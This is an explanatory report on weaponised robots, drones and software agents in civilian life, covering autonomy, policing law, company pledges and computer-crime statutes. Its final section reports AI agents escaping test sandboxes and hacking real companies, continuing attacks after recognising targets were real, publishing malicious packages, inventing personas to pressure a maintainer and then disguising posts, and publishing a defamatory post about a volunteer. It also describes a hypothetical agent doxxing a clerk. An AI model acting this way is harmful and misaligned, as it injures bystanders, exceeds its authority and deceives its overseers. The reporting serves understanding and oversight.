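# Weaponised bots used against people in civilian life: ethics and legal limits

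## What is a weaponised bot, and when does it act on its own judgement?

A weaponised bot is a robot, drone or software agent that someone has equipped or directed to harm a person, their property or their computer systems. Civilian examples include a police robot that carries a weapon, a burglar alarm that squirts pepper spray, and an AI program that breaks into a company's server. Much of the vocabulary comes from war, because armies have used such machines for much longer than police forces or householders have. The dispute about civilian bots is mostly over when, if ever, a machine may act against a person without a human deciding that it should, and how the law can prevent it from doing so in other cases.

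### Robots, agents and weapons

The word "robot" has no settled definition. In *Regulating Police Robots*, the legal scholars Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari use a broad "sense-think-act" definition, under which a robot is a mechanical object that senses its surroundings, processes that information and acts on the result. They count both remotely steered drones and self-driving cars as robots. They also report that other scholars think people, algorithms and ordinary machines overlap too much for any good legal definition to exist.

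The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes technical standards for industry, has a stricter definition. Its *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. Autonomy means the machine's ability to perform intended tasks based on its current state and sensing, without human intervention. The standard calls a manipulator that a person operates from a distance a "robotic device" instead.

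A ban on armed robots that copied the ISO wording might not cover the machine that police in Dallas used to kill a gunman in 2016. They attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, a type that Isaacs and colleagues describe as largely remote-controlled. The broad sense is more useful for discussing harm, because the victim is hurt whether or not the robot is remote-controlled.

A software agent is an AI program that pursues a goal by taking actions itself. It sends messages, runs code or fills in forms, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text for a person to use. It has no body and takes its input from files, web pages and the replies of other computers.

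A weapon is anything made or adapted to injure or disable. The Dallas robot became a weapon when officers attached the explosives. A less-lethal weapon is meant to stop or hurt rather than kill. The Geneva Academy's *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* lists batons, pepper spray, tear gas, electroshock weapons such as the Taser, and water cannon. These weapons are called "less-lethal" rather than "non-lethal" because they can still kill.

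### Who does what in a use of force

Imagine a guard robot with a canister of pepper spray in a closed warehouse at night. A man climbs in through a window with something long and metallic in his hand. Any use of force against him has five steps:

1. **Detect.** Someone or something notices that a thing is moving by the window.
2. **Identify.** It is a man and not a fox, a burglar and not the cleaner who lost his key, a crowbar and not a torch.
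3. **Decide.** Should anyone use force on this man, now, and how much?
4. **Act.** Aim and release the spray.
5. **Stop.** End the spray when he drops the bar, and don't start again when he stumbles forward half-blind with his arms out.

If the robot is *remote-controlled*, a guard at a screen does the detecting, identifying, deciding and stopping, and the robot acts on her command. The robot can help her a good deal without changing this. Isaacs and colleagues describe "assisted teleoperation", in which a robot avoids an obstacle that its operator has steered it towards, or helps with gripping an object. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the law of war, draws a similar line for weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) does not count weapons as autonomous if their only autonomy is in navigation, or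 in locking on to a target that a person has already chosen. So a drone that flies itself across a city but fires only when an officer presses the trigger is a remote-controlled weapon in its use of force.

If the robot is *supervised*, its software detects the man, classes him as an intruder, and then follows one of two designs. Under an approval design, it sprays him only if the guard presses "yes". Under a veto design, it sprays him unless she presses "no" within, say, five seconds. If she is away from her desk, the man is sprayed only under the veto design, which is therefore very close to full autonomy. The ICRC also calls such systems autonomous. It reports that human operators supervise in real time almost all autonomous weapon systems now in military use and can intervene, and it gives the example of defensive systems whose users can cancel an attack.

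If the robot is *autonomous*, nobody needs to watch it. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has switched it on. Sensors measure heat, light, movement, weight or sound, and the weapon fires when the readings fit a "target profile", a generalised description of what to strike. For the warehouse, the profile might be "warm, upright, moving, between eight in the evening and six in the morning". Both a burglar and a cleaner would fit it. The ICRC (2026) says the user of such a weapon "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck", or exactly when or where.

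A weapon can use force autonomously without being sophisticated. The ICRC notes that an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI, and it counts land mines as simple examples. A spring gun, which is rigged to fire when an intruder trips it, works in the same way. It has more autonomy over force than even the most advanced drone if an officer decides when the drone fires.

It is therefore a little odd to speak of a machine's "own judgement". The ICRC objects when proponents describe autonomous weapons as making decisions, because a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The ICRC seems right about who has to answer for the result. But the manager who switches on the warehouse robot at eight o'clock decides only that it will spray whoever fits the profile. He makes no decision about the man in the window, because he doesn't know the man is there. The lack of a specific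 human decision is central to the definition in Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General. Under that definition, an autonomous weapon detects a target and applies force to it on the basis of sensor inputs "rather than an immediate human command". In the sense that matters for law and ethics, a machine acts on its own judgement when no human has judged the particular person on that occasion.

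The labels describe how a machine is used more than the machine itself. Isaacs and colleagues point out that the same robot may be steered by hand for one task, navigate under supervision for another and patrol alone for a third. A change of settings could turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one without changing how it looks from the street.

Many critics respond by demanding "meaningful human control", meaning that a human should understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. How much this requires is disputed. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military affairs website Grounded Curiosity, sets a demanding standard. Human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control during use, the user must understand both the system and its surroundings, and the system may have to run at human speed. By that standard, the guard with five seconds and a blurry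 picture hardly has control, even though he has a button to press.

### Why the place matters

Two bodies of international law govern how states use force against people. The ICRC explains that the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies only during armed conflict. Human rights law applies in both peace and war. Human rights law and each country's domestic law mainly govern the force that police use and, according to the ICRC, the force that soldiers use when they do police work.

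The rules on force in war and in policing start from opposite presumptions, as explained by Gloria Gaggioli, a legal adviser at the ICRC who edited the report of its 2012 expert meeting on the subject. In war, the law presumes that force against an enemy fighter is necessary. Soldiers may attack him because of his status, whatever he is doing, unless he has surrendered or become defenceless. Police must "capture rather than kill" a suspect unless his conduct at that moment poses an imminent threat to life, so they must arrest even a known murderer if they find him asleep.

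Three rules cover most cases in civilian life, and a quarrel over a parking space illustrates them. Suppose one driver shouts that he is going to break the other's nose.

- **Imminence** asks whether the threat is about to happen. While he is shouting from across the road, it isn't. When he is a metre away with his fist drawn back, it is.
- **Necessity** asks whether anything milder would do. If the second driver can lock his door and wind up the window, he doesn't need to hit anyone.
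- **Proportionality** asks whether the harm done exceeds what the threat justifies. If the lock is broken he may shove the man away, or punch him. He may not run him over, even if the car is the only means he has left, because a broken nose does not justify a death.

Criminal codes differ in details such as whether a person must retreat when he safely can. As the car example shows, force can be necessary and still disproportionate. Gaggioli makes the same point about police, whose use of potentially lethal force against a person who poses no imminent threat of death or serious injury is disproportionate even if nothing else would work.

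The law of armed conflict and the law of policing both have rules called necessity and proportionality, and people often confuse them. In war, proportionality protects civilians near the target from excessive harm, but does not take into account harm to the fighter under attack. In policing, the life of the person targeted must be considered along with the lives of bystanders. The duty to take precautions also differs. Soldiers must take care to spare civilians, whereas police must try to avoid using force and, when they can't, use as little as possible.

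An autonomous weapon matches sensor readings to a target profile. In war, a profile can describe at least some lawful targets, such as an incoming missile or a warship, and the ICRC reports that militaries generally use autonomous weapons only against objects of that sort. Lawful human targets are much harder to describe, even in war, because a soldier laying down his rifle to surrender may look the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which using these weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

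The problem is harder in the warehouse. Being a burglar does not make a man a lawful target, so the profile can describe only his conduct, which can change from one second to the next. Amnesty International argues that police must therefore keep reassessing the situation for as long as it lasts, in order to avoid force or keep it to a minimum. The same robot may well match profiles more reliably in a warehouse than on a battlefield, since the ICRC observes that hacking, deceptive signals and enemy countermeasures make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. But a more reliable match would still not show whether the man with the bar was about to hit somebody.

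Gaggioli notes that human rights treaties formally bind only states. Householders, private schools and software companies are subject to ordinary criminal law and the law on compensation for injuries. What the particular person was doing also matters under both, so the parking-space questions come up for private owners as well as police.

### Four test cases

**Case A: the police robot.** A man with a gun has barricaded himself in a flat. An officer outside steers a robot to the door, watches through its camera, and fires its weapon. This is a remote-controlled weapon, and the officer decides whether to fire. She sees less than she would from the doorway, but she is in less danger, which bears on whether she needs to fire.

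**Case B: the home sentry.** Before going on holiday, a householder installs a device above his back door and sets it to spray irritant at anyone who comes in at night. The device is autonomous because the householder has decided only that intruders in general should be sprayed, and nobody decides whether to spray the particular person who walks in. That person may be a thief, or a neighbour who has smelled gas.

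**Case C: the school drone.** A gunman enters a school. A pilot in a distant control room flies a drone down the corridor and hits him with a less-lethal weapon. The drone is remote-controlled, and the pilot decides whether to use the weapon. The pilot may work for a private company rather than the police. The threat is about as grave and clear as a threat can be.

**Case D: the software agent.** A woman tells an AI agent to get her a refund from an airline, but a clerk refuses. Without being asked, the agent finds the clerk's home address and publishes it next to false accusations, or breaks into the airline's booking system and issues the refund itself. The agent is autonomous, and no human decides to harm anyone.

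| Step | A: police robot | B: home sentry | C: school drone | D: software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Officer, by camera | Device | Pilot, by camera | Agent |
| Identify | Officer | Device, by profile | Pilot | Agent |
| Decide | Officer | Nobody, about this person; the owner set the rule | Pilot | Nobody; the user set only the goal |
| Act | Robot, on command | Device | Drone, on command | Agent |
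| Stop | Officer | Device | Pilot | Agent, unless the user notices |

Case D fits the definitions worst. Nobody directed the agent to harm anyone, so it counts as a weaponised bot only because someone gave it the means to do so: an email account, web access and the ability to run code, which also make it useful for ordinary errands. It does not fit the ICRC's account of an autonomous weapon either, which involves physical sensors and a target profile. The sentry's owner could at least read its profile and consider who else might match it, but the airline customer has no profile to read because the agent singled out the clerk by working out what was blocking the refund.

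Police law on necessity and proportionality concerns physical force, which the agent never uses. The more obvious legal questions are about computer intrusion and harassment. Most such offences require some guilty state of mind, and in Case D it is hard to say whose that would be. The householder in Case B wanted somebody sprayed, but the airline customer in Case D only wanted her money back.

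## Which armed robots and drones exist outside the military, and who decides whether they are armed?

Police use robots for first response, law enforcement, proactive policing and force, according to Isaacs and colleagues. Armed machines are still rare outside armies. Police in Dallas improvised one in a single night, San Francisco authorised them but reversed the decision within a week, and the company Axon announced an armed drone, then put it on hold. In 2026, though, a Florida high school installed drones that can hurt a gunman.

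### Dallas and San Francisco

Case A, the barricaded gunman, is fairly close to what happened in Dallas in July 2016. Micah Johnson, an Army veteran, shot dead five police officers at the end of a protest march and took cover inside a college building. After about two hours of negotiation, Police Chief David Brown asked his officers for a way to end the standoff without sending anyone down the corridor. They fixed roughly a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to Johnson and set off the explosive, killing him. Brown said afterwards that the other options would have put his officers in grave danger.

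This seems to have been the first time American police killed someone with a robot. Neither the manufacturer nor the city council had any say that night. Nobody disputes who decided on the killing, though lawyers still argue about whether it was lawful.

California law requires police departments to get their elected council's approval for a policy on military-style equipment. In 2022, the San Francisco department's draft policy allowed officers to use a robot to kill when there was an imminent risk to life and no other kind of force would work. The department said it had explosives in mind and did not plan to mount guns on the robots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that police acquire equipment for extreme situations and end up using it in everyday ones, which it called "mission creep". Its example was the Predator drone, a military aircraft that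 has flown over protests.

The city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three on 29 November 2022. A week later, after what Gizmodo called a fierce public backlash, the supervisors reversed their decision and banned robots from using deadly force. *Massachusetts legislature to consider bill banning armed robots* (Wessling, 2023) describes the second vote as unanimous and the ban as temporary, because the board sent the matter back to committee and could vote on it again. The ban covers only deadly force, so it does not cover a robot that carries pepper spray.

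### Drones against school shooters

In June 2022 Axon, the American company that makes the Taser, proposed putting one on a small drone. Nine days earlier a gunman had killed nineteen children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, while police waited outside the classroom for more than an hour. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, wanted drones stationed in schools so that a human operator could fly one to a gunman and shock him.

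Axon had an ethics board of outside experts for such questions, which had earlier prompted the company to keep facial recognition off its body cameras. A few weeks before the announcement, most members had voted against even a small police trial of Taser drones. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, says he "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting it. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), nine of the twelve members resigned within a week, writing that they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner. Axon paused the project and later bought a company that makes drones for the military.

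Some of the objections apply to any weapon that a person fires remotely. The Policing Project, which Friedman founded at New York University, warns that an officer may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against someone in front of her. It also warns that weapons can misfire and that outsiders can hack the system.

Campus Guardian Angel, a company in Austin, Texas, has got further with much the same idea. Its founder, Justin Marston, told Tampa Bay 28 that he thought of it after seeing how well small drones worked against armed men in Ukraine (*Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*). His drones carry sirens, flashing lights, pellets that go off with a bang, and pepper spray, and they can also ram a person.

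A member of staff who sees someone with a weapon presses a panic button, which alerts a control room in Austin, more than 1,000 miles from the Florida schools. Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes how the team there divides the work. One pilot finds the school's police officer and talks to other officers as they arrive. A "threat tracker" looks for and follows the person with the gun, while a colleague chooses the most useful camera views. The team also includes a tactical commander, typically with hostage-rescue experience, and four more people who keep in touch with police, teachers and whoever raised the alarm. Once the team has identified its target, the drones go in. The company aims to respond within five seconds, reach the gunman within fifteen and incapacitate him within sixty.

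This is almost exactly Case C, including the pilots being private employees. According to Roebuck (2026), in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, the company would not wait for police approval in an emergency, and its sixty-second target would leave little time to do so. The risk is that the pilots misidentify the shooter. Deltona High School in Volusia County, where the drones first went live, also has a sheriff's deputy on site and "guardians", the armed staff whom Florida allows in its schools. A man running down a corridor with a gun may be one of them, which is presumably why one pilot's job is to find the officer.

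The pilot schemes that the company announced for autumn 2026 have begun in Florida. The state gave $557,000 for schools in three counties and has since added money for three more districts. Deltona has about 40 drones in a few busy places such as the cafeteria, the gym and the auditorium, and the company said it did not mean to cover the whole school at first. Georgia approved $550,000 for five high schools, but *US states test drones to respond to school shootings* (Demir, 2026) reported in May that the state had not yet chosen them.

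No published test shows that the system works. By October nobody had used it in a real shooting. In the public demonstrations EFF has seen, drones crash into stationary mannequins in controlled conditions, not into someone who is running or shooting. EFF also asks what happens when a gunman fires at a small moving drone with pupils fleeing behind it. Bill King, one of the company's founders, argues that anything that makes a gunman do something other than shoot people is a win. He would be right if the drone reached the right man and drew no fire towards anyone else, but the demonstrations test neither condition.

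### The immigration agency's robot dogs

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) plans to use Spot, an unarmed four-legged robot made by the Massachusetts company Boston Dynamics. Spot climbs stairs and carries cameras and gas sensors. One of the few rules specific to these robots is Boston Dynamics' ban on arming them.

*ICE wants a fleet of Boston Dynamics robot dogs* (Popa, 2026) reported at the start of September 2026 that ICE had posted a plan to spend between $1 million and $2 million on the robots, without competition between suppliers, for delivery to Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia. ICE later published a notice that it was researching the market for four-legged robots. Scripps News' *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* reported that ICE had since committed $1.3 million to Radeco, a Connecticut dealer, for four robots with accessories, including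 a five-foot arm that can look on top of closets and bunk beds. ICE says that officers will operate the robots remotely to inspect tunnels and other dangerous places, and that they will not replace human judgement.

Boston Dynamics told Scripps News that any suggestion that the robots would support detentions or deportations was false. An ICE spokesperson was less definite, and is quoted in FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts* as speaking of giving officers the equipment "to safely arrest and remove criminal illegal aliens". In the same year, ICE also moved to buy gloves that give electric shocks. The agency now has both robots and less-lethal weapons on order, though nothing suggests that it means to combine them.

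### Home-made weapons, and police drones abroad

Anyone with a few thousand dollars can buy the parts of an armed robot. *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, a note on a state bill by the law firm Mintz, mentions Americans selling robots fitted with flamethrowers and mounting machine guns on robot dogs. The best-known product is the Thermonator, a four-legged robot with a flamethrower on its back, which an Ohio company put on sale in 2024 for under $10,000. Its owner steers it and fires the flamethrower. Criminals also have armed drones, and Mexican cartels drop home-made bombs from consumer camera drones.

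In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana flew drones that dropped tear-gas shells on farmers marching towards Delhi. A human operator decides to drop the gas, but it spreads over whoever is underneath, so they aren't deciding about each person it affects.

Since March 2025, a Haitian government task force, with help from foreign contractors, has flown small drones loaded with explosives at the gangs that hold most of the capital. In September 2025, drones aimed at a gang leader's birthday gathering in the Cité Soleil district killed at least eight children, according to relatives and local activists. Whether the fighting in Haiti amounts to an armed conflict is disputed, so it is uncertain whether the strikes fall under the law of war or the much stricter law of policing.

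### Has any of these machines decided to use force?

In every case above where a machine used force, a person gave the order, as far as anyone has reported. Apart from simple devices such as the spring gun, there is no confirmed case in civilian life of a robot or drone choosing a person and using force on its own decision. Software agents have acted against people and systems without instructions, but they use no physical force.

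Autonomy is advancing faster in drones. Many American police departments now run "drone as first responder" programmes, in which a drone leaves a rooftop dock and reaches an emergency before any patrol car. Adam Bry, chief executive of Skydio, the largest American drone maker, argued at a conference in August 2026 that these programmes cannot grow with one pilot per drone (Police1, *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*, 2026). A network of 15 docks might have 15 operators, he said, but one with 168 drones would need "a gymnasium full of people flying". He wants the operator to manage the mission while the drone flies itself.

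Having one operator watch several drones matters little when they carry only cameras. If they carried pepper spray, the operator would have less time to judge the person on each screen, even if she still pressed every trigger herself. An understaffed department would also have a reason to let the software suggest targets, which would make the weapon a supervised one.

### What the robot makers promised

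In October 2022 six companies signed an open letter pledging not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese firm Unitree. In *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities*, Boston Dynamics says that a small number of people had threatened public trust with "makeshift efforts" to arm robots on general sale.

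The signatories promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible". They said they did not object to existing technology that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. The letter therefore mostly concerned hobbyists and the companies' own conduct, and it set no penalty for a signatory that broke its promises.

Unitree's robots have since appeared with weapons attached. Reporters who looked at the Thermonator thought its body was a Unitree robot. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog firing a rifle during an exercise with Cambodian troops, and outside observers identified it as Unitree's too. The company says it does not sell to the military. That may well be true, because buyers can get a Unitree robot from a reseller and attach whatever they like, and the company's promise gives it no way to stop them.

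Boston Dynamics has more control than most manufacturers over how its robots are used, because it sells expensive machines to known customers. Its terms of sale forbid using its robot dog, Spot, as a weapon or to harm or intimidate anyone, and American police buyers must publish a policy on how they will use it. It is unclear what happens to a customer who breaks the terms. NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026) reported that the company had promised "appropriate measures" against misuse but did not answer questions about what those would be.

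Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explained to FedScoop why this matters in the field. Agents could use the robots to pen in migrants they are chasing. The agent holding the controller could stop this at the time, and a court could stop it months later. Boston Dynamics could enforce its sales contract against the buyer or refuse the next order, and the threat of refusal would have some influence on an agency that depends on one supplier for parts and software. Neither step would help the people already penned in.

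Skydio went back on its assurances about weapons. In 2020 it published principles that include the sentence "We will not put weapons on our drones". A year later Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, counted Skydio among the companies with measures to stop customers from arming their robots. On a podcast in June 2026, Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said he had "gotten some things wrong" in this area. He said earlier statements had led people to believe that Skydio would prevent the military from putting weapons on its drones, and that it would not do so.

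A Skydio drone had already been armed before the company changed its no-weapons pledge. DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) reports that American soldiers in Germany dropped live grenades from one in 2025, using a 3D-printed release. Some people at Skydio wanted to stop the Army's experiments but lost the argument. DroneXL says Skydio's principles ruled out exactly this. Read strictly, the pledge covers only what Skydio itself mounts, and the soldiers fitted the release. But if that reading is right, the pledge never had much content, because customers could always fit weapons themselves.

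Bry gave two reasons, according to The Verge's *Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn't draw red lines*. He thinks soldiers who answer to elected leaders are better placed than engineers to make life-and-death choices. He also warned of adverse selection, in which conscientious buyers obey a ban while terrorists and hostile states ignore it. DroneXL grants that this problem is real, but adds that the argument conveniently removes every limit on what a defence contractor may sell. The adverse-selection argument is also weaker for police, because a ban that only law-abiding customers obey is still useful when the worry is what a law-abiding police department will do with its equipment.

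### What the AI developers' rules cover

AI companies can withdraw their product in a way that robot makers can't, because most customers reach the model over the internet. In January 2025 videos spread of a motorised rifle that an engineer known online as STS 3D had connected to an OpenAI model. He told it in ordinary speech that he was under attack from the front left and front right, and the rifle turned and fired what appeared to be blanks. He decided when it should fire, and the software worked out where to aim. OpenAI said it had identified a breach of its policies and told him to stop.

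The policies OpenAI adopted in October 2025 forbid ordinary customers to use its services to develop, procure or use weapons, including conventional ones. Anthropic's usage policy also bars customers from using its models to produce, modify or design weapons. In February 2025, by contrast, Google removed from its AI principles a commitment not to pursue AI for weapons.

Governments can negotiate different terms. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that the US defence secretary ordered officials to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which includes the red line "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The article considers this a weak limit, because there is no agreed definition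 of an autonomous weapon and the Pentagon directive that the agreement refers to permits such weapons so long as there are "appropriate levels of human judgment".

OpenAI says that it will enforce the limit by keeping its models in data centres, because a weapon making split-second decisions must carry its model on board. That reasoning is plausible for a missile over a battlefield with jammed signals but, as the STS 3D videos show, not for a rifle on a stand in a room with a good internet connection. A company can also cut off only people who have accounts with it. A hobbyist could build the same turret with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, and nobody could cut off his access.

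### Do company ethics decide?

In June 2026 EFF claimed that whether American police arm their drones now depends more on companies' internal ethical commitments than on laws made by elected officials. In November, Guariglia (2026) went further in EFF's *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, writing that no laws protect residents from policing with armed drones and robots.

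The November version is too strong if taken literally. North Dakota has barred its police from putting lethal weapons on drones since 2015, and a 2018 federal law forbids flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached without the aviation regulator's permission. But these laws mainly cover weapons that can kill or seriously injure, and North Dakota's does not restrict less-lethal weapons, the kind Axon and Campus Guardian Angel chose. The California legislature passed a broader bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

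The June claim fits the Axon episode best, since no specific law prevented the Taser drone and Axon itself paused the project. But "ethical commitments" is a generous description. The company's ethics board had already advised against a much smaller trial, Smith announced the project anyway, and the pause came after resignations and public anger. Axon sells mostly to public bodies, so it has a strong interest in not frightening voters, and that interest may have influenced the decision more than any principle.

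The other cases fit less well. In Dallas, company rules played no part because police already had a robot and explosives and could combine them without a supplier's help. In San Francisco, elected officials made the decision twice, but they voted only because a state law required police to ask them. Legislators in Florida and Georgia have approved money for drones that carry pepper spray, although EFF treats lawmakers as absent.

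Bry told The Verge that a city council has to approve every contract Skydio has with a police customer, so residents can turn up and object. This is a real check, but it doesn't cover federal agencies such as ICE, which don't answer to city councils. Councils also vote on camera drones before anyone has attached anything to them, and the soldiers in Germany needed only a 3D-printed part to do so. DroneXL's editor found a similar gap in how police use the cameras. Bry likens his drones to a "flying body camera" that goes to a known emergency, but the editor watched New York police keep Skydio drones hovering above protesters, bringing them down only to change batteries.

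EFF's claim therefore holds for one kind of machine, the ready-made drone with a less-lethal weapon that a company sells to local police. Suppliers have a lot of control over whether these drones are armed, because few departments would build their own, and the number of suppliers is shrinking. In November 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (Roebuck, 2026) reported a $1.2 billion deal that will make Axon the only seller of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada. Neither company has announced an armed police drone. But Axon, which shelved its Taser drone, will now sell drones made by Skydio, which regrets its assurances about weapons. A city that wants its drones to stay unarmed would be safer writing that into its own law or its purchase contract.

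## What have software agents done to people, and is it a crime?

Software agents have broken into companies, tried to trick people into running harmful code and published an attack on a man's character. Whether any of this was a crime depends mostly on whether a human meant it to happen. An attack is directed if a person sets the agent on a target, and undirected if the agent attacks someone without being told to, as in Case D, where an agent sent to get a refund attacked the airline's clerk. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) made a similar distinction after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. In previously known AI hacking, it noted, criminals had told the software to break in and stayed involved to some degree.

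### An espionage campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented directed attack. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025 it detected the group using its Claude models against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a few of them and took login details and internal data.

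People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of what to copy. Between those decisions the agents worked alone. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure, and the company can see only what happened inside its own product. In the terms used for physical weapons, this was a supervised attack with an approval design.

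The hackers falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Criminal law settled this sort of case long ago by holding people responsible for what they get others to do unknowingly. For example, a man who sends a small child to fetch a neighbour's wallet is guilty of theft, whatever the child believes about the errand.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

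Three of the four undirected attacks below began in cybersecurity tests, in which examiners measure how dangerous a model is by asking it to break into a practice target. They usually switch off some of the safeguards that ordinary customers get, to see what the model can do without them.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several OpenAI models, chiefly an unreleased research model, got out of a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, to find answers to their exercises. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and some private data. METR, an independent research institute, counted about 700 agents in the attack and about 1,200 that exchanged messages on an improvised message board, according to the Washington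 Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI had authorised attacks on practice software but nobody had authorised one on Hugging Face, and OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed". The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected to the tests. Most of the agents already had the correct answer and kept going because they expected the grader to check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

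Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

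- In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Another model, Mythos 5, published a booby-trapped software package in a public library for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model stole that company's credentials and used them to get further in.
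- An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Opus 4.7's written reasoning shows that it also recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system, but it carried on. None of the people running the tests noticed at the time, and neither did the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach when it published its account.

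The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, which is software that volunteers maintain and anyone may use. It invented several people and used their accounts to press a real maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to other people to try to get them to run the code.

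The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had not told them to leave strangers alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. It had also set up some of the exercises wrongly, which led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. This explains only part of the behaviour, since some agents did the same with correct instructions. AISI remains unsure how far the agent understood that its targets were real people.

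The fourth case happened outside a laboratory. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used charting library matplotlib, turned down a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human to understand each contribution. The agent then researched him and published a long post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and guarding a "little fiefdom". Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post mixed real details with invented ones. The agent later apologised, but the post stayed up. Shambaugh worries most about what an employer's AI tool would conclude about him from it.

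The post certainly existed, since the German technology site heise covered it at the time (Mossdorf, in *WTF*). It is less certain that the agent acted alone. Its anonymous operator came forward and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. He had set the agent up to contribute to scientific software and blog about its work, and he usually answered its questions with "you respond, dont ask me". The personality file he published included instructions not to back down, but also not to be an "asshole". He left the agent running for six days after the post appeared. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent acted without direction, 20 per cent that the operator directed it and 5 per cent that a human wrote the post while pretending to be an AI. Nobody has been able to check the operator's account.

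### What the offences require

The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and the British one is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The table lists their main offences and the harassment and stalking laws that best fit an abusive agent.

| Offence | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, taking information | Entering a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intends the access |
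| CFAA, damage by code | Sending a program or command that damages a computer | Knows about the sending and intends the damage |
| CFAA, reckless damage | Entering without authorisation and causing damage | Intends the access; is reckless about the damage |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Making a computer do something in order to get access without permission | Intends to get access and knows that it is unauthorised |
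| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Doing something unauthorised in relation to a computer | Knows that it is unauthorised; intends to impair the computer or is reckless about that |
| UK Protection from Harassment Act 1997 | Harassing a person on at least two occasions | Knows, or ought to know, that it is harassment |
| US federal stalking statute | A course of conduct, including online, that causes fear or serious distress | Intends to kill, injure, harass or intimidate, or to spy on the victim for one of those ends |

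The hacking offences easily cover the people behind the espionage campaign, who wanted access and knew they had no permission. It makes no difference that software did most of the work. The British wording suits cases involving agents particularly well, because the prohibited act is simply *causing* a computer to perform a function. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so the offence would cover someone who tells an agent to get into whatever it can.

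### Where the hacking laws fall short

The conduct in the undirected attacks is not in dispute. Hugging Face's servers count as protected computers under the CFAA, which covers practically any computer connected to the internet, and the company had not agreed to the intrusion. Above the Law, a legal news site, compared the statute with OpenAI's own account of the attack and found that the attack met both conditions.

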